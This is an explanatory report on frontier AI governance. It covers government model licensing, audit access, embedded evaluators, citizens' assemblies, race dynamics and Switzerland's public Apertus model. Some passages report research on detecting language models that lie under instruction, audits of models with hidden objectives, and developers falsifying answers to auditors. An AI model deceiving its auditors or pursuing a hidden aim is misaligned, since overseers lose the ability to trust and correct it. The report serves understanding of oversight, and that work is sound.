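METR could criticise Anthropic's case but had no power to keep a model off the market. The US government showed in June 2026 that it had that power.

An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models will not treat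 a request from the same government as optional.

Under the government's framework, companies do not choose their inspectors, and inspectors can return without an invitation. This avoids the main weakness of METR's position, but the public learns much less. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which tests a model has to pass, who runs them, or whether the government treats every company alike.

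The secrecy matters because public oversight is supposed to serve the public. A government that quietly decides which models may be released could be preventing a disaster, favouring a friendly company or keeping the strongest tools for itself, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. In one of the coup scenarios described by Davidson and colleagues, a head of government replaces staff with loyal AI systems. Inspection run entirely by the executive branch is weak protection against that.

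### What access buys

Disputes about audits are usually disputes about access, with auditors asking to see more of the model and companies refusing. Goyal and colleagues measured how much access is worth compared with two other things an auditor could ask for, more queries to the model and more computing power. They built an artificial auditor, a small neural network called a probe, trained it to do an audit, and recorded how its accuracy changed as they varied three resources:

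- **Access.** At the lowest level the probe sees only the model's final answer. At the next it also sees the numerical score behind the answer, or the probabilities the model gave to its words. After that it sees the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of calculation between input and output, beginning with the one nearest the output and working backwards.
- **Data.** This is the number of queries the auditor can make.
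- **Compute.** Here it means the number of parameters in the probe, as a stand-in for the auditor's own computing power.

They trained the probe 64 times at each combination of the three, with different random choices each time, for three kinds of audit.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
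| Catch a falsified answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier sorts cases into two classes, as a bank's software might when it approves or refuses loans. The fairness gap is the difference between the classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained their classifiers on artificial data and deliberately gave the classifiers gaps of many sizes.

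Seeing inside the model hardly helped with this task. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. A little statistics shows why queries count for so much. Suppose a model approves half of each group, and an auditor simply counts approvals among n people, half from each group. The typical error in the estimated gap is then

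√(0.25 ÷ (n/2) + 0.25 ÷ (n/2)) = 1/√n

This is 0.5 with 4 queries, which is useless, and 0.1 with 100. A trained probe can do better than counting because it has learned what such models are usually like. But the outputs already contain the information it needs, so the main limit is the number of outputs it receives.

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's question and returns the model's answer to a different one. To make the cheating hard to spot, the researchers picked the most similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by the chance that it would assign a higher suspicion score to a falsified answer than to an honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

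A probe that saw only final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all the other settings, access to the score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input still carries traces of the question the model really received. With all of this access, the average was still only about 0.7. More queries helped up to about a hundred per model, and larger probes rarely helped. Of the three tasks, this one is closest to the case of a company trying to fool its inspectors, and neither more queries nor a larger probe made up for a lack of access.

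The third task used real language models. The researchers took transcripts in which each model judged whether statements were true, sometimes with an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had that instruction and got wrong a statement that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The scores show a partial exchange between data and access:

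| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Giving the probe thirty times as many transcripts improved its score nearly as much as giving it one hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. On average, then, a company could show auditors a single layer and withhold the rest without weakening the audit much. But the results varied by model. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, deeper access also kept improving the score, and extra data could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

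The scores fell sharply when the researchers tried the probes on other kinds of lie, such as pretending not to know the answer to a question from a user who means harm. With the most data and full access, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie consisted of changing an answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More data often made things worse, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the lies they were trained on. A bigger probe helped a little. These results make it harder to certify a model as honest, since an auditor can't know beforehand what kind of lie to expect.

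These experiments were much smaller in scale than a frontier audit. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the largest language model had 72 billion parameters. Many of the charts show the best of the 64 runs as judged on the test data, which somewhat overstates the auditor's performance. Better methods might also achieve more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights or training data, but they cite *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues had teams look for an aim hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, and a team limited to the API did not. An inspector looking for a secret loyalty would be in much the same position as these teams.

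Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose, which would give companies and auditors more to bargain with. For example, a company that refuses to open up its model to a fairness auditor could offer thousands of extra queries instead, with little loss to the audit. Extra queries would not be an adequate substitute if the auditor suspected the company of falsifying answers.

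### What companies are protecting

Companies have real reasons for limiting access. They want to protect trade secrets, and training data and user records can include private information. Even ordinary API access carries some risk, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have used it to work out features of a model's design, extract pieces of its training data, and find ways around its safeguards. It also makes distillation possible, which is training a new model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some of the company's safety information would be useful to malicious actors, and that its figures on compute and training are commercially sensitive.

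Outsiders can't tell whether a secret protects the public or the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see nearly everything, including model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff, but publish only part of it. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a redacted one. Financial auditors and computer security testing firms already work in similar ways.

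Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company supplies and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the proposal makes it the baseline for frontier AI generally. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including AI that it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

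Giving auditors access would not make them independent. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, would supervise auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. An audit would also lapse when its assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might do such audits, including METR, so they have an interest in the outcome, although an industry acting in its own interest would not usually propose a body that could strike off its members.

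### Inspectors with company laptops

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access without waiting for the others. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. The company was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

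*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

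These terms are much better than the ones METR had at OpenAI, where the company could remove almost any non-public information. They are also better than those of METR's November study of Anthropic, which gave Anthropic the same right. How much more the public learns will depend on how Anthropic interprets the categories, because a lot of evidence about AI research could count as a detail of model architecture.

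A month before the team's start became public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

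The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whose powers come from the law, whereas METR's powers still come from Anthropic, even under the October terms. Gyges is less convincing on independence, given how often METR has contradicted Anthropic in print. Still, METR's footnote about the OpenAI inquiry shows that it considers its relations with companies when choosing its wording. Some people want citizens' assemblies to witness pledges like Anthropic's, so that any breach would at least be public.

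Voluntary inspection also misses developers that do not take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that these companies could lose control of AI agents working inside them. SpaceXAI, the other leading developer, did not participate.

A company can also change the standard against which an auditor judges it. METR compared Anthropic's models with a threshold that Anthropic had written, and the August risk report lists revised thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to the company's safety policy. The policy's third version had already dropped an important commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not show that the risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Nathan Calvin,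 a critic of the company's safety record, complained about this change and that Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

### From pledge to law

The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would make some of this compulsory. Goyal and colleagues cite it as an example of federal legislation that would require audits of frontier AI companies. A legal duty would deal with Gyges's point about authority, since a company could no longer end an inspection by withdrawing its consent. The duty alone would not determine how much auditors may see or publish, the points on which METR's inspections had problems.

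Anthropic's own draft bill, which it had shared with Congress, leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Calvin objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a company from developing or releasing a model. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden a good deal of state law. Amodei replied that Anthropic had played a key part in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version of it, but agreed that the company could have handled the draft better.

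## Citizens' assemblies and public input into how models behave

An auditor needs a standard to judge a model against, and AI companies have written most of those standards themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried asking the public how a model should behave. Some reformers want to go further and let randomly selected citizens choose a model's rules, or help decide how fast companies build stronger models.

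### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the experiment in which public input most directly shaped a model. They asked about a thousand Americans for rules and trained a model on the result. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

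They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. The model is then trained on many of these choices to give the kind of answer the judge prefers. Changing the list changes what the judge picks, so outsiders who write the list have a fairly direct influence on training.

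A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but not in race, which it could not track. The researchers screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. However, AI will also affect the roughly four in ten who had not.

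Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements and let participants add new ones only after casting 30 votes. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that no constitution could fulfil. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

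The researchers didn't simply take the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other, and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 72% of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have narrowly missed it. The researchers chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

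*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is unfair as a description of the scoring, which gave the smaller group something close to a veto, but it is accurate for minorities too small or scattered to form a group of their own. If 5% of each group rejects a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.90 and goes in, however much it matters to the 5%.

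The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and turned them into instructions for the judge, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

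Finally, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

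Raters also compared how harmful the models were and put them 22 Elo points apart. On the usual Elo scale, one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely significant, and it is hard to tell which model did better because the paper labels the scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

The two models differed most clearly in their answers. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model declined more often, probably because its constitution emphasised impartiality so heavily. As a result, its answers matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well than the other model's did, even though its constitution came from a representative sample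 of the public.

Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The constitution also gave no guidance on what to do when principles conflict, which left that to the model. The scoring made this gap more serious because it selected statements that nearly everyone liked. On the median statement, votes to agree and disagree were 75 percentage points apart. People who all want a chatbot to be honest and respectful may still disagree about which should come first when an honest answer would hurt someone.

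Anthropic took one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, into the constitution of its Claude 3 models in 2024, according to the documentation for those models. It has not given the public a comparable role since. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore complained that a small internal team had written Claude's new constitution, released that January, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Anthropic consulted far more people in 2025, when an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But the interviews mostly covered how people used AI and hoped to use it, and the users had no vote.

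### What OpenAI asked, and what it changed

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to build and test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported that one team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. Both findings make it harder to settle a model's values with one survey.

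OpenAI then formed a "collective alignment" team to incorporate public views into its models. The team's work affects the Model Spec, a public document describing how OpenAI's models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a larger study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then compared these with a reasoning model's rankings of the same answers, based on the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If this figure compares answers two at a time, as OpenAI's wording suggests, random guessing would produce 50% agreement.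 Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes and submitted them for internal review. Reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also considered dangers that participants had no reason to think about while ranking answers one prompt at a time, such as people using a permissive rule for mass manipulation. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that OpenAI updated its rules on political content. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

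OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training may lag behind the Model Spec, so changes to the document may not reach the product immediately. It also explains that a broad group of OpenAI staff approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several sources of changes. Landemore, who advised the 2023 grant programme, wrote that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

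Anthropic and OpenAI both acted mainly on points where people agreed, which is where a company least needs the public's help. The companies kept the power to decide contested questions and how strong a model to build.

### An assembly as witness

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) consider how strong a model to build, and how soon. Tang is Taiwan's former digital minister and a fellow of the Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run Anthropic's 2023 experiment. The essay appeared in September 2026, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had quickly agreed with him, but Landemore and Tang point out that agreement among chief executives does not stop the race. American companies say that China will win if they slow down, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint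 would give the other an advantage.

Landemore and Tang argue that the competitors need assurance more than they need a world authority to force them to slow down. Assurance requires a way to verify that everyone has slowed down and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators with employee-like access could verify this. But rival companies, and especially rival governments, have little reason to trust evaluators who work at a company's invitation and apply that company's own risk thresholds.

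The same problem affects the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that self-regulation works for stockbrokers only because a federal agency oversees it, and that the AI companies' body has no such overseer.

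Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. They had made a similar case with Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). A lottery adjusted to mirror the population selects the members, who hear from experts and debate before making recommendations. The lottery is the main guarantee of independence, because no company or president chooses the members and they don't have to seek re-election.

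Landemore's August essay gives a fuller, three-stage plan for a global process. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and have a draft within months. People would then debate the draft online, with AI systems chairing the discussions. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate but also cite, and which can damage the reputation of those who ignore it.

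She expects refusal to bring practical penalties too, including exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for chips. The assembly couldn't impose these itself, so it would depend on governments and companies to do so, including the ones it is supposed to watch.

It would be hard to make an assembly independent of governments. For Beijing to trust it, it would need Chinese members, and Washington would have to believe that those members could speak freely. Organisers could hardly recruit them by lot in China without the government's permission. The members would also depend on evaluators for nearly all their information about what was happening inside a company.

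### Is the race a stag hunt?

Whether a witness would help depends on what kind of race this is. Landemore and Tang compare it to a stag hunt, from a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Everyone would rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that another will.

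Simple numbers show how strong this fear can be. Suppose there are two labs, and each does better the higher its payoff. These are the payoffs for one of them:

| | Rival paces itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab paces itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **This lab races** | 3 | 3 |

If the rival paces itself with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so the lab should pace itself only if p is above 3/4. A lab that is 70% sure its rival will pace itself will therefore race, even though both labs would prefer to slow down together. A believable witness could raise the lab's confidence above 75% and change its decision without any threat.

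This gets harder with more labs. If pacing succeeds only when all five leading developers take part, each lab has to be 75% sure that all four others will. If their decisions are independent, it has to be about 93% sure of each one.

The argument also depends on how much a lab gains by racing while its rival holds back. Call this payoff r. Pacing is better when

4p > r × p + 3 × (1 − p), which means p > 3 ÷ (7 − r)

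| Payoff for racing alone (r) | How sure the lab must be of its rival |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 3.5 | 86% |
| 3.9 | 97% |
| 4 or more | No level of confidence makes pacing the better choice |

When r is above 4, the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off slowing down together. Assuring a lab that its rival has slowed down is useless and may even backfire. If r is 5, a lab that sees its rival racing gets 3 by racing too, but a lab that is certain its rival has slowed down can get 5 by racing.

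A penalty could turn the game back into a stag hunt. With r at 5, the expected penalty for racing alone must exceed 1, so a penalty of 2 is enough if the chance of getting caught is above one half. Evaluators and an assembly could raise that chance, but somebody else would have to impose the penalty, which is the coercion Landemore and Tang hoped to avoid.

They put r, the payoff from racing alone, below 4 because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether it is below 4 depends on how likely and how bad ruin is. Suppose winning the race safely is worth 10. If a disaster is worth 0, racing alone is worth less than 4 only when the chance of disaster is above 60%. If a disaster is worth −30, a chance above 15% is enough. Two labs with the same information could therefore be playing different games, because one takes the danger more seriously.

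President Trump seems to put r well above 4. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Austin, Trump also threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. Such a threat lowers the reward for pacing together. If that reward falls from 4 to 2.5, a lab does better by racing even when it trusts its rival completely. The accord that the companies later signed at the White House allowed them to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the administration can still use antitrust law against coordination it dislikes.

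The chief executives' statements are weak evidence that they see a stag hunt, because someone who intended to race would also want rivals to slow down. The stag hunt probably describes some of the companies better than it describes the two governments. Landemore and Tang think that the race between governments gives the companies their best excuse.

### A council backed by federal contracts

The People's AI Constitution Council proposed in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) would have a stronger way to influence developers. A lottery would choose 100 people from across the United States, who would be briefed on AI for three months before starting two-year terms. They would select three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain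 federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

This plan is less ambitious than a global assembly but easier to carry out. It needs one government instead of many, and a company that ignored the council would lose money. Frazier expects large firms and other customers to prefer models that meet the same standard, which would extend the council's influence beyond government. However, the council would have no say over the pace of development, and nothing would stop it from choosing three constitutions that the companies had written.

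The government would also have a lot of influence over the council. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would vet the briefing material, analyse the submissions and test how models trained on each constitution performed. It could also recall the council if advances in AI made a constitution inadequate. The same department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Frazier wants a citizens' council partly because so many Americans distrust Congress, but he would have an executive branch agency prepare the council's decisions.

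### Objections, and the record of past assemblies

Organisers can influence any such process, even before participants arrive. In Anthropic's experiment, researchers wrote the opening statements, moderated the rest, set the cut-off for selection and reworded the statements that passed it. They published their data and code, so others can check these choices. OpenAI chose the prompts that its participants saw. Landemore's first stage would give AI companies even more influence, because their models would ask the questions and summarise the answers. She acknowledges the danger and cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. To counter this, she proposes that people debate the AI-written draft in the later stages and that the United Nations convene the final assembly.

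A more common complaint is that assemblies have no binding power. France's climate convention is the best-known test. Its 150 members met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a post by an advocate of government by lottery, reports that more than 60% are now policy. That figure depends on how much a government can weaken a proposal and still count as having carried it out, and the most important proposals may well be among the rest. Ireland is a stronger example of a non-binding assembly leading to change. Its citizens' assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. Parliament had agreed to consider the assembly's advice, and voters had the final say.

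Online consultation without such a commitment has a poorer record. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, warns from experience in the United States and Singapore that online platforms can attract many participants without giving them real influence. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, but according to Frazier, the effort failed because of low turnout. Choosing participants by lottery avoids the turnout problem, since it needs only a few hundred willing people, but it can't make a company follow their recommendations.

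Assemblies are also slow. The French convention met over seven weekends, which suited a problem that will last for decades, but a frontier developer may release several models in a year. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that citizens set limits before an emergency and judge afterwards whether officials respected them. This suits rules about what a model must never do, but it suits the witness role less well, because a company that broke a pact could gain months of advantage while the members were still hearing evidence. A standing assembly could respond faster than one that organisers had to recruit each time, and a University of Edinburgh report, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, recommends a permanent one for the United Kingdom.

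Scale may be less of an obstacle than expected. The European Union has held ten panels with about 2,000 randomly chosen citizens in all, which shows that people from many countries can deliberate together. But their governments already shared the institutions that held the panels, and the United States and China share no similar institutions for AI. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, but its first subject was climate.

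Some people doubt that ordinary citizens know enough to judge frontier AI. Anthropic's researchers had enough trouble with uninformed participants that they screened them out, even though the task was only to vote on short statements. Defenders of assemblies answer that members can learn, which is the premise of Frazier's three-month briefing, and that the hardest questions are about values. A nurse can judge as well as an engineer how much risk to accept for faster medical research. But whether a lab has trained a stronger model than it admits is a technical question, and assembly members could only decide whom to believe.

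Surveys suggest that many Americans would rather leave such questions to experts. One survey, cited in Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance*, found that Americans trust independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI. The public's view on the pace of development is already fairly clear. Hendrix found that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly could work out what people would give up for a slower pace, which pollsters seldom ask.

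## Publicly funded models and computing: Apertus and the public option

Under a public option, a public body builds an AI model or a computing centre itself and offers it alongside commercial ones. A citizens' assembly, by contrast, can tell a company how its model should behave, but the company still owns the model. Apertus, a family of open language models from Switzerland, is one of the best-documented examples of a public option. Two public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025.

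Supporters of a public option want people to have access to a capable model even if a company raises its prices or withdraws its model. They want the public model to set a standard that private firms have to beat, for example on the use of other people's writing. They also want the public to have a say in the design, and universities and public agencies to keep enough skilled people to build such systems and judge what companies are selling.

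Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding goal in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. They want there always to be at least one fully open model with capabilities close to those of the best private systems. "Fully open" means that the developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights. They find bottlenecks in compute, data and models, because public projects depend on a few dominant suppliers. They propose public computing for open projects, shared datasets with rules against companies simply extracting the value, and one leading "capstone" model with smaller specialised ones around it. New public institutions would coordinate this work without trying to own every part of it.

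The white paper also ranks projects on six levels of "publicness". At level 1, a company shares some of its software. OLMo, a fully open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is at level 5 because it relies on commercial computing. Spain's Alia, which uses public data, models and computers, is at level 6. Apertus came out four months after the white paper, but it seems to belong at level 6 too.

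### How Switzerland trained it

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the first version, describes models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The training text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. The team used Alps, a supercomputer at CSCS with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. Training the larger model took several months on 2,048 to 4,096 of those chips.

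The Apertus team followed unusually strict rules for training data. Website owners can tell automated crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but many AI datasets include pages that were copied before the owner objected. The team checked the January 2025 versions of these files for the two million web domains that supplied the most text, half of them English. If a site barred AI crawlers, the team deleted all its pages from the collection, including copies dating back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. The team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission and kept those sites' pages.

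The team also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. During training, it left some tokens out of the error calculation to keep the model from memorising passages. This suppressed word-for-word recall even of texts that were repeated 128 times during training.

The Apertus release included the weights, checkpoints saved during training, the code, and scripts for rebuilding the training data. METR had to negotiate with OpenAI for much less. Anyone can examine Apertus using its weights and training data. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, access to a model's weights and training data was enough for three teams to find its hidden aim.

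The report also describes what went wrong, so other public projects can avoid the same mistakes. Switching to a different number format sped up training by 26%, but the model's errors jumped after about 300 billion tokens and the team had to switch back. The 70-billion-parameter model improved less than expected near the end of training, probably because the team had made each adjustment to the model too small. A tight schedule left no time to test other sizes.

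### How far it is from the frontier

Training the larger model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens), or 6.74 × 10²⁴ by Hernández-Cano and colleagues' more detailed estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 74 times the more detailed figure.

The main Apertus run used about 6 million chip-hours. At the same efficiency, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 445 million. The 10,752 GH200 chips in Alps can supply at most 94 million chip-hours a year, so the run would occupy all of them for at least 4.7 years. The Apertus team estimates that its chips used 5 gigawatt-hours of energy, about as much as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre draws in four hours.

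Money is a smaller obstacle than these comparisons suggest. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the Apertus run would have cost $12 million and the Grok-sized one $890 million. A rich country could afford the second sum, but it would have to pay again for each new generation, and developers use most of their computing for work other than these runs. For the next version of the Swiss model, for example, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project received 9 million chip-hours, while the logged training runs for its two main models used about 2 million. The 2 million does not include later stages of training, evaluations or trial runs.

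For Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, the team continued training the first version's models. The smaller model was trained on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on another 2 trillion, which brings the larger model's total training compute to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both now accept images and sound, can reason at length before answering, and can read four times as much text at once. The table gives scores in per cent for the base models, before the training that turns them into chatbots. Qwen3.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

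| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3 (32B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.8 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 36.0 | 43.8 | 48.0 | 78.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.0 | 70.7 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 55.9 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 98.7 |
| Average of six multilingual tests | 52.7 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

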